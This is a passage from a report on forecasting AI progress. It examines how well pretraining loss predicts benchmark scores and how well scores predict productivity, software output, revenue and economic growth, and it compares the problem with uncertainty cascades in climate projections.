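These forecasts worked for models trained on the same or similar text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that models of different sizes with equal loss got equal scores if they shared the same training text, tokenization and architecture.

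In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested which of these conditions matters most by plotting the loss of more than 6,000 saved models on ordinary text against their loss on test questions. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate passages from one collection shifted it slightly. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, hardly moved it.

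A better architecture affects scores mainly through the loss, which the previous link covers. Better training text can also raise scores at the same loss, but outside forecasters have no good way to correct for this effect because leading developers rarely publish what text they use.

### Tasks that do not follow the curve

Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 tasks from a set of 46. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 and plotted the scores against loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, improved along a smooth, predictable curve. The other 28 behaved in one of these ways:

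- The score got worse as the loss fell, which researchers call inverse scaling.
- The score changed direction, for example by rising and then falling, so the trend depended on which models the researcher happened to train.
- The score improved overall, but with too much scatter for a useful forecast.
- The score had no visible relationship with the loss.
- The score stayed flat and then climbed steeply along an S-curve, so the weaker models gave little indication of where it would end up.

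The 39 per cent figure depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as smooth, and on models that are tiny by 2026 standards. Some tasks might look regular over a wider range of losses. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models with similar losses, but did in a second group whose losses varied more.

Changing the text used to measure loss can also reverse a conclusion. To compare models trained on different collections, researchers measure every model's loss on the same validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on RedPajama with models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, using a conversational question-answering test. When they measured loss on C4, RedPajama looked like the better training text because its models reached good scores at a higher loss. When they measured loss on computer code, C4 looked better. One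 likely reason is that RedPajama contains code, so its models have a low loss on code that is unrelated to their conversational ability, and their conversation scores look poor for that loss.

The details of a test also affect how its scores scale. Scores on Commonsense QA, a set of multiple-choice questions, scaled smoothly in one group's experiments but changed direction in another's, partly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues left out another task because a version of the testing software had marked the wrong answers as correct.

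The two groups' results are compatible, since one group averaged selected tasks and the other counted how often single tasks improve smoothly. A forecaster who wants to predict a broad index such as the ECI is closer to the first case, which is the more favourable one. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will be able to do a particular job can't assume that performance on that job will improve smoothly.

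### How a smooth quantity becomes an erratic score

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced where the regularity disappears. For five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, rose closely with training compute for about 90 per cent of questions (a rank correlation above 0.75). The test software then rescales the probabilities of the answers on offer so that they add up to one, and the rescaled probability of the correct answer tracked compute that closely for only about 40 per cent of questions. The software marks a question right if the correct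 answer has the highest probability, and these marks tracked compute on even fewer questions.

Benchmark scores are hard to predict from loss mostly because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01. A larger model, which is better at recognizing plausible answers, gives them 0.06 and 0.07. The correct answer has become three times as likely, as a scaling law would predict, but the model now gets the question wrong. A forecaster would need a second scaling law for the wrong answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues think one may be possible. A smoother scoring rule that gives partial credit for confidence did not restore the relationship between loss and scores.

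This explanation applies to multiple-choice tests. Many newer benchmarks ask a model to write something or complete a task, and models fail these more often because many steps must all go right than because a wrong answer is tempting.

### Sudden gains

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Wei and colleagues concluded that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. If that is true in general, a chained model cannot forecast new abilities at this link, however accurate its loss forecast is.

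*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, had earlier attributed the jumps to the researcher's choice of metric instead. In an invented example of how this can happen, a test requires a ten-token answer and gives credit only if all ten tokens are right. With an exponent of −0.15 and no floor, the loss on each token halves with every hundredfold increase in compute.

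| Compute | Loss per token | Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 67% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The third column rises steadily, while the fourth is close to zero for the first two rows and then climbs quickly. A researcher who looked only at the fourth column might conclude that the ability appeared without any earlier progress.

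Task length also affects how much an error in forecast loss changes the predicted score. The chance of getting every token right is e^(−n × loss), where n is the number of tokens, so its elasticity with respect to loss is −n × loss. At a loss of 0.10 per token, that is −1 for a ten-token answer and −10 for a hundred-token answer. If compute turned out to be twice the forecast, the score on the short answer would be about 10 per cent higher and the score on the long one 2.7 times as high. Long answers therefore behave like the steep curve in the earlier example, and short ones like the shallow curve. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

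Later work suggests that the metric explains only some of the jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports that researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and inside models during a single training run. Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, whichever metric the researchers used. This threshold is of little help to forecasters because they can't locate it until some model has crossed it.

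*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a case where no choice of metric could help. A transformer with too few layers can't solve a certain retrieval problem, however much text it has seen, and harder versions need more layers. The problem is artificial, though, and the result doesn't show how many useful abilities work this way.

Some jumps in benchmark scores may simply reflect a shortage of models to plot. Earlier analyses sometimes had only five or so models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) plotted dozens of models on four tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Wei and colleagues had labelled all four emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. With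 more models, the jumps became smooth S-curves, and Ruan and colleagues could often use models that did only slightly better than guessing to predict where scores would climb.

The dispute matters less to a forecaster than its intensity suggests. For an employer who needs all ten steps of a job done correctly, the sudden rise in the last column of the table is real, even if a smoother metric shows gradual improvement. The smoother metric gives advance notice of that rise if someone has measured it and knows how it converts into finished jobs.

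### Skipping the loss

Ruan and colleagues used benchmark scores instead of pretraining loss. They looked for a few underlying abilities that could account for the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. One general ability explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and adding two more, which mostly reflected reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97 per cent. Within each family, the general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability.

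"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fits curves to the 47 models with the least compute and uses them to predict the scores of the other 30. It uses the same approach to predict GPT-4's results on tests of multi-step tasks from weaker models. The curves were published in May 2024 and checked that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions on the emergent tasks held up well.

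However, this method predicts a model's score on a harder task from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, and a model planned for 2029 has no scores yet. When Ruan and colleagues used training compute as the input instead, their predictions were much worse. They can convert a model's abilities into the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it, but this is a form of effective compute, with the same uncertainty about algorithmic progress.

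Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict accuracy instead of choosing a formula. The training data were 9,504 curves, each showing how one model's accuracy on one task changed during training. Given the first fifth of a new training run, the network predicts the rest. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula. The comparison unfairly favoured the formula, because the researchers gave it the true future loss of every model.

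The network also uses the loss on each token of a validation text, not just the average, because two models with the same average loss can be good at different things. This accounts for only about 10 per cent of the improvement. The other 90 per cent comes from replacing the formula with a network that also takes the task's earlier scores as input. A task's past scores therefore seem to predict its future scores much better than the loss does, which somewhat favours extrapolating scores directly.

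The network gives ranges as well as single predictions. Its 80 per cent ranges contained 77.6 per cent of the results, so it is only slightly overconfident. But predicting the end of a run from its first fifth means extrapolating just fivefold in compute, with the same model, the same text and no post-training. Hu and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers, on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

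Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* that other researchers have tried grouping tasks into clusters and forecasting only the clusters that scale predictably. This improves the forecasts by leaving out the tasks that are hard to predict, which is reasonable if the forecaster cares about the tasks that remain.

### A ceiling on scores

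Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after post-training, rather than the score of a single model. They used about 5,000 models that others had tested and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they fitted an S-curve that should lie above 98 per cent of the models at any level of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give scores of 83 per cent for following instructions, 54 per cent for hard mathematics problems and 42 per cent for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

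The researchers tested whether the curves last by fitting them to one period, usually three months long, and comparing them with models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. This test is lenient, because a curve set far too high would have every model below it and still be only two points off. On a second measure, which also penalises curves that are too high, the S-curve did about a fifth better than a flat line that ignored compute.

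The comparison covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods. Within that range, the relationship between compute and the best score was fairly stable from one quarter to the next. A chained model depends on that relationship holding for runs larger than any so far, which the comparison did not test.

Before post-training, individual models with more compute often scored lower than models with less, because developers use different text and methods. The best scores after post-training rose with compute much more consistently. Like Ruan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying abilities explained nearly all the variation in scores. Only the main one clearly rose with compute. Forecasting general ability from compute may therefore be reasonable even though forecasting a model's particular strengths is not.

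### Scores that rise without a lower loss

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score of a 13-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems rose from 3 to 94 per cent between the earliest and latest models in their data, which cover 2022 to 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a test that relies more on knowledge, they estimate a rise from 15 to 52 per cent.

Post-training probably explains much of this. Developers use it to train the model to produce correct solutions or working programs, rather than to predict web pages better. Scores can therefore rise while the loss on ordinary text stays the same or gets worse. A curve that converts pretraining loss into scores can't account for this improvement, a limitation Gadre and colleagues acknowledged by leaving post-training out of their study.

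The size of the effect depends on the task. According to Zhang and colleagues, models that have only been pretrained already score close to the best post-trained models on knowledge tests, but far below them on mathematics and instruction following. Practice can't easily teach a model facts it never read, but it can teach the model to use what it knows over many steps.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning methods could match GPT-4.5 with a tenth of its pretraining compute. In the Chinchilla formula, ten times as much compute lowers the reducible loss by 29 per cent. Even with a perfect loss forecast, a forecaster who fitted a loss-to-score curve to models without reasoning and applied it to a reasoning model would get the score wrong by about as much as a 29 per cent error in the reducible loss would cause.

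Some of the higher scores might come from leaked test questions. Zhang and colleagues checked this for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by testing whether models released after the competition did better on it than their scores on an older test would predict. Across 90 models they did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so leaks probably aren't the main explanation for the AIME 2025 scores.

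It is harder to say how far reinforcement learning can go, because there is less evidence than for pretraining. It seems to work better on models that have had more pretraining. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, the effect of model size on the best mathematics score was about three times as large for the latest models as for the earliest. In newer releases, the curve rose mainly for models with a lot of pretraining compute. The gains of 13-billion-parameter models fit this pattern, since training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens still takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The pseudonymous writer tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, cites open-source experiments with the same result. If it holds, the effects of the two kinds of training multiply, so a forecaster can't account for post-training by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

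The gains also depend on which tasks developers train models on. According to the same essay, models trained to be good at chat play chess worse than models closer to their pretrained state, and covering every customer's needs would take reinforcement learning in very many fields. Pretraining improves many abilities at once, which is one reason average scores track loss so closely. Reinforcement learning may make the average a poorer guide to any one task than it used to be.

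### Was GPT-4.5 on trend?

GPT-4.5 is the best-known test of whether more pretraining still raises scores as expected. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as the next step in scaling up pretraining, and many users were disappointed. It scored lower on some benchmarks than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost about a fiftieth as much to use.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Meta's methods probably changed little in that time, so the differences in score should come mostly from compute. The essay extends the trend to GPT-4.5, assuming the model used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, or about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4.5's scores were on the trend or slightly above it.

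This result supports the link, but only weakly. The compute figure is a guess within the tenfold range of Epoch AI's estimates, and a higher figure would make GPT-4.5 look worse against the trend. OpenAI and Meta also trained on different text, and work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggests that this alone could shift the curve. One reader objected that post-training had become more effective between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and perhaps more focused on the tests people use, so nobody can separate the two effects without access to the models before post-training.

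If GPT-4.5 was on trend, it disappointed because users compared it with models that had benefited from two years of other improvements. Models from mid-2024, such as GPT-4o, had matched or beaten GPT-4 at a quarter to an eighth of its size, and the reasoning models had gone further. A forecaster with the right compute, loss and pretraining curve would have predicted GPT-4.5's scores reasonably well but would not have known that a much smaller model would beat it.

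### When a forecaster can rely on the link

Loss predicts benchmark scores best when a developer is about to train a larger version of an existing model, because the developer can keep the training text and post-training the same, average over many tasks, and refit the curve with small runs. Even then, the results of Gadre and colleagues suggest that the forecast gets worse quickly beyond a 20-fold increase in compute, unless the developer has larger models to anchor the curve, as Meta did.

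Someone outside the company who is forecasting five years ahead has none of these advantages. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it will increase more than 3,000-fold over that period. The training text and post-training will also change, and today's benchmarks will probably be saturated. The forecaster can still predict that a broad average of scores will improve with compute, and roughly how fast, but needs a measured trend for a particular task to predict its score in a given year.

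The resulting error in dates may be tolerable. If a change in post-training is worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and training compute grows fivefold a year, a forecast that ignores the change will predict capabilities about 17 months too late. Ignoring several such changes would make the error larger.

Curves fitted today risk the opposite error. Post-training began as such a small part of each run's compute that developers could scale it up a hundredfold while only doubling the total, and they can do that only once. A forecaster who extends the gains of 2024 to 2026 without allowing for this will predict high scores too early.

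## Do benchmark scores predict economic effects?

In each earlier link, forecasters predict a number that a computer produces, such as a loss or a score. In the last link they predict hours saved, products shipped and money earned, and no fitted formula converts scores into any of these. Forecasters have timed people working with weaker and stronger models, compared developers with and without AI, extrapolated the revenue of AI companies, and added up AI's effects on tasks across a whole economy. Their estimates differ by much more than forecasts of chip output do.

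### Stronger models and faster work

The most direct experiments measure how a model's training compute affects the work people do with it, without using benchmark scores. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators online and randomly gave each one either one of 13 language models or no model. They translated short English texts, which took about ten minutes each, into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and earned a bonus for high grades. Translators with a model took 31 per cent less time than those without. Each tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut the time by 12.3 per cent and raised the grade by 0.25 points out of seven.

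The elasticity of a translator's time with respect to compute is therefore about −0.06, so a threefold error in forecast compute changes the predicted time by only 6 per cent. The choice of formula matters more. The 12.3 per cent saving comes from a formula in which time falls by about 51 seconds for each tenfold increase in compute. When Merali fitted the logarithm of the time instead, the saving was about 9 per cent. The two formulas differ little within the experiment, which covered just over two orders of magnitude of compute. Four orders of magnitude further on, an average of 414 seconds falls to 211 seconds with the first formula and 285 with the logarithmic one.

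The average also combines very different results for slower and faster translators. For each tenfold increase in compute, translators who had been slow on a first text without AI cut their time by 21.1 per cent, while the faster ones cut theirs by 4.9 per cent.

In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the experiment with over 500 managers, consultants and data analysts. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a report on a company's expansion, analysing test data and making slides. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the time by 6.3 per cent, half the figure for translators. The p-value was 0.31, so chance alone would produce an effect at least this large almost a third of the time. The implied 95 per cent range is from about 16 per cent less time per tenfold increase to 6 per cent more.

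Merali found a firmer trend when plotting time against the model's release date, with each year of progress cutting the time by 8 per cent (p = 0.04). In this experiment, forecasting from release dates therefore had better support than forecasting from compute. Merali attributes 56 per cent of the yearly gain to compute and, by subtraction, 44 per cent to algorithms. Moving the compute estimate by one standard error either way would put compute's share anywhere from almost nothing to more than the whole gain.

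On the writing and analysis tasks, Merali also had experts grade answers that the models produced alone. Those grades rose by 0.51 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above six out of seven. People who worked with the same models averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had, because they improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. A model's score when working alone, which is what a benchmark measures, therefore did not predict the quality of the work people produced with it.

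The setting may explain some of this. Most participants came from an online research platform, and they did short tasks for strangers. An employer who noticed the pattern could tell staff to send the strong model's draft unchanged. The models also ran in a plain chat window with limited access to tools. AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on the writing and analysis tasks, but by $0.34, statistically indistinguishable from zero, on tasks that needed several steps in other software. Agents that can use that software themselves might do much better.

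### Developers with and without AI

Benchmark scores have risen most visibly in software development, where METR has tested whether the gains carry over to real work. In the first half of 2025, it asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. METR published a 50-minute time horizon for the best model during the same months, so these developers were slower with AI while benchmark scores were rising.

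A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. These estimates correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both intervals include zero effect.

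METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Time measurements were also unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

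A trial can greatly understate uplift if developers hold back even a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most. One participant admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer submits 80 hours of ordinary work, on which AI saves 4 per cent, and holds back one such 20-hour task. The trial will measure an uplift of 1.04. All 100 hours of work would take 76.8 + 2 = 78.8 hours with AI, an uplift of 1.27. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a 6 per cent speedup across the whole sample, and about 20 per cent under assumptions deliberately chosen to give a high estimate.

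METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much AI had increased the value of their work, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR expects speed to overstate value because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive dashboard for data that nobody urgently needs.

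Even the lower figures may be inflated. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was recording a slowdown among a different group of people. The developers in that trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew this, gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey. METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public output of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

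The AI Futures Project's uplift method extrapolates uplift minus one, so its results depend on whether uplift is taken from trials or surveys. That quantity is 0.04 on METR's lowest estimate and 3 on an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, who reported an average fourfold speedup. The 75-fold difference equals about 31 months of growth at the five-month doubling time that Kokotajlo assumes.

### Bottlenecks

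A trial that times single tasks also doesn't measure what happens to the work afterwards. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review the code. If writing code takes a third of the week, doubling its speed saves a sixth of the week, an uplift of 1.2. Writing code instantly would give an uplift of 1.5. The steps that don't speed up limit the uplift for the whole job, however fast the other steps become.

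Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

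| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI, as a multiple of the level without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A forecaster could defend any row of this table as "the effect of AI on software output", but lines of code rose 17-fold and releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces. More have appeared since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

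Companies show the same pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from a firm that tracks the work of engineering teams at about 700 companies. It compared companies that had adopted AI tools with those that hadn't yet. In the August version of the paper, coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30 per cent. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out a rise of more than 12 per cent. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent more changes back. In October, *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's digest of AI news, summarised press coverage of the research as more code but no more shipped software.

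Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that in the new version lines of code rose by 44 per cent and finished tasks by 13.7 per cent, the latter a result of borderline significance. The revision added only five months of data and made some changes to the sample of companies, but the new estimate for finished tasks is above the upper limit in the August version. The finding has changed from no increase in finished software to some increase, and agents have improved since the data end.

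While a bottleneck lasts, it lowers the elasticity of the link, so even a large mistake about how much code AI can write changes the forecast of finished software very little. But the forecast then depends on how long the bottleneck lasts. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years in two ways. If review continues at its present speed, software output rises by 57.8 per cent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4 per cent, to 2.8 times the level in the first simulation. No benchmark of coding ability would show which result to expect. Most of the companies had already adopted AI tools for reviewing code by 2026, but people still did most of the reviewing.

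### From scores to revenue

Revenue avoids some of these problems, since customers pay for what they find useful. The AI Futures Project's revenue curve, on which the leading company's revenue rises tenfold for every 15 ECI points, has this form:

revenue = present revenue × 10^((ECI − 161) / 15)

Each additional point raises revenue by 17 per cent, so small errors in the score become larger errors in predicted revenue. The 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5's score was seven points wide, which corresponds to a 2.9-fold difference in revenue.

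The developers mostly use the curve in the opposite direction, to estimate a score from a guessed revenue. Because the curve is steep, a revenue guess that is wrong by a factor of two changes the score by only 4.5 points, which is less than four months of progress.

The curve can't continue for long, whether it is used to predict revenue from scores or scores from revenue. On the curve, a gain of 45 points would take a company's revenue from $50 billion to $50 trillion, nearly half of the world's present output. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown well before that. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the developers' central estimate of current growth is five- to sevenfold. Over three years, tenfold annual growth multiplies revenue by 1,000, sevenfold by 343 and fivefold by 125. The developers also acknowledge that revenue depends on factors the curve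 omits, such as profit margins and the share of a company's chips that serve customers.

Companies have also missed their own revenue forecasts. In October 2026, as AI Forecast Ledger noted, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. This happened despite GPT-6 Astra's lead on the ECI. The shortfall doesn't refute the curve, which follows only whichever company leads. But forecasts of computing power often start from one company's plans, as the model by Whitfill and colleagues did with OpenAI's spending projections. A company that earns less than it planned may have to buy fewer chips.

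What customers pay is also an imperfect measure of what they gain. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms had adopted AI only shallowly, mainly by buying subscriptions. They also found a "productivity paradox", in which a technology spreads before its benefits show up in the figures, and think delayed revenue probably explains it. If they are right, AI companies' revenue could run ahead of the effects on the rest of the economy for some years.

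### From tasks to national output

Economists can skip scores and revenue and estimate the effect on the whole economy from the tasks that people do. The best-known attempt is by the economist Daron Acemoglu (2024). As Merali restates it, the calculation multiplies four numbers:

gain in output = share of tasks exposed to AI × labour saved on each × labour's share of costs × share of tasks worth automating

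Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9 per cent) by the share of those worth automating (23 per cent), the labour saved on them (27 per cent) and labour's share of costs (57 per cent). The result is a 0.7 per cent gain in total factor productivity over ten years, or less than a tenth of a per cent a year.

Merali kept the first and third numbers and changed the other two, once after each experiment.

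| Version | Gain on each task | Tasks worth automating | Gain in output over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 27% | 23% | 0.7% |
| Merali, after the translators | 61.2% | 100% | 6.9% |
| Merali, after the other professionals | 175.1% | 100% | 19.9% |

Merali has good reasons for both changes. The 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to buy cameras, whereas running language models for all 300 translators cost less than a dollar. The 27 per cent was the average of two experiments with models that had already been replaced by better ones. But the 61.2 per cent depends on developers training models with 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030, which is five orders of magnitude more than was used for the models in the translator experiment and about three more than the largest runs of 2026.

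The 175.1 per cent has a different problem, because it is in the wrong unit for the formula. Merali starts from the finding that people with AI earned 81 per cent more per minute, then assumes that the time per task keeps falling by 8 per cent a year. After five years, a worker with AI completes 2.75 times as many exposed tasks as a worker without it. But Acemoglu's formula uses the share of labour saved, which can't exceed 100 per cent. A worker who is 2.75 times as fast saves 64 per cent of the time. Using that figure, the gain in output is 7.2 per cent instead of 19.9.

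Exposed labour makes up 11.3 per cent of all costs in this calculation (0.199 × 0.57), so if the mix of work stays fixed, making that labour free would cut costs by at most that much. A gain of 20 per cent requires demand for the exposed work to grow greatly, with the extra work valued as highly as the rest. This may happen with software, but neither experiment tested that assumption.

All three versions hold the share of exposed tasks constant. In Epoch AI's GATE, the share can rise towards 100 per cent as training runs get larger, and growth can become very fast. The result then depends on how well plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two must be used in fixed proportions and higher the more easily one can replace the other.

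How much AI can raise output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a simplified calculation that leaves out capital, AI does a share x of all tasks in unlimited quantity and people divide their work among the rest. If σ is below one, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − x)^(1/(1 − σ)) times its original level. Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort in software. Davidson's best guess for AI research, which gave the power of three in his formula for research output, corresponds to a σ of two thirds.

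| Share of tasks AI does | Highest possible output if σ = 0.25 | Highest possible output if σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2.5 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 22 times | 1,000 times |

If AI took over half of all tasks in ten years, growth could average up to 10 per cent a year with the lower value and 23 per cent with the higher one. Both values are defensible, but neither describes the whole economy. The lower one at least comes from data, though from an industry where people still review most of what AI produces. GATE's results should fall short of such ceilings while there are too few chips for all the digital workers companies could use.

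Because GATE's chain is a loop, an error in this last link also affects the earlier ones. A forecaster who overestimates growth will also overestimate next year's spending on chips.

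## How climate science handles the same chain of uncertainties

Climate forecasts also depend on a chain of steps, and scientists have measured the uncertainty in those steps for decades. People emit greenhouse gases by burning fuel and clearing land. Oceans and plants absorb some of the carbon dioxide, and the rest raises the concentration in the air. The higher concentration warms the planet, which changes temperature and rainfall by different amounts in different regions. Those changes affect rivers, harvests and buildings.

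### The cascade of uncertainty

Climate scientists usually draw this chain as a pyramid that widens towards the bottom. *Navigating Cascades of Uncertainty* (Smith, Wilby and colleagues, 2018) traces the picture to the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who drew an "uncertainty explosion" in 1983. High and low emissions lead to different amounts of warming, climate models respond differently to the same emissions, and each choice of settings multiplies the possible outcomes again. The version in general use, from *Robust adaptation to climate change* (Wilby and Dessai, 2010), starts with the future of society and ends with the ways people might adapt.

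New and Hulme (2000), in *Representing uncertainty in climate change scenarios*, represented this chain of uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation for the United Kingdom. Each of 50,000 runs drew one of four emissions scenarios and a climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide). It then drew one of 14 simulations of regional climate and added random natural variation. New and Hulme fed the resulting temperatures and rainfall into a model of river flow. For an illustrative river in Scotland, the chance of a 20 per cent increase in yearly flow rose from 5 per cent in 2000 to 50 per cent in 2100. The simulation left out uncertainty in the river model. Eight of the 14 regional simulations came from one climate model, which therefore had more weight than the other six models together.

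New and Hulme cautioned that the uncertainties do not necessarily add or multiply. The climate scientist Ed Hawkins later drew the pyramid from real model results in *The cascade of uncertainty in climate projections*, on Climate Lab Book, and its layers differed greatly in width. He noted that uncertainty might even shrink for some impacts that depend on several variables, such as heat stress. This could happen if the models that project the most warming for a region also project the driest air, because people tolerate dry heat better.

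The same lesson applies to AI forecasts. The link from compute to loss shrinks input errors and a steep benchmark curve enlarges them, so the number of links is a poor guide to the width of the final range.

Treating related inputs as independent can make a forecast's range too wide or too narrow. In *Climatic implications of revised IPCC emissions scenarios, the Kyoto Protocol and quantification*, Dessai and Hulme (2001) sampled emissions, climate sensitivity and the land's uptake of carbon independently, and noted that this could overstate the uncertainty if the inputs are related. In AI forecasts, slower compute growth probably also slows algorithmic progress, so sampling the two independently makes the range too narrow.

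### Which uncertainty is largest, and when

*The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) divides the uncertainty in temperature projections among three sources. Natural variability is the fluctuation that would occur without human influence. Model uncertainty is the disagreement between climate models given the same emissions. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing what people will emit.

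Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, repeated the exercise with newer models. They treated total variance as a sum:

total variance = natural variability + model differences + scenario differences

To measure natural variability, Lehner and colleagues calculated the variance between runs within each of seven published sets of model runs. In each set, a modelling centre had run one model 16 to 100 times from slightly different starting conditions. Averaging the runs in a set gives that model's response to emissions, and the variance between the averages of different models measures model uncertainty. For scenario uncertainty, they averaged all the models under each emissions path and took the variance between paths.

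The table gives each source's share of the variance in local ten-year average temperatures, averaged over the globe. CMIP5 and CMIP6 are two successive international collections of climate models. The natural variability shares are what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Decade | Collection | Natural variability | Model differences | Scenario differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | CMIP5 | 55% | 14% | 31% |
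| 2015–2024 | CMIP6 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | CMIP5 | 9% | 26% | 65% |
| 2045–2054 | CMIP6 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | CMIP5 | 2% | 24% | 74% |
| 2085–2094 | CMIP6 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

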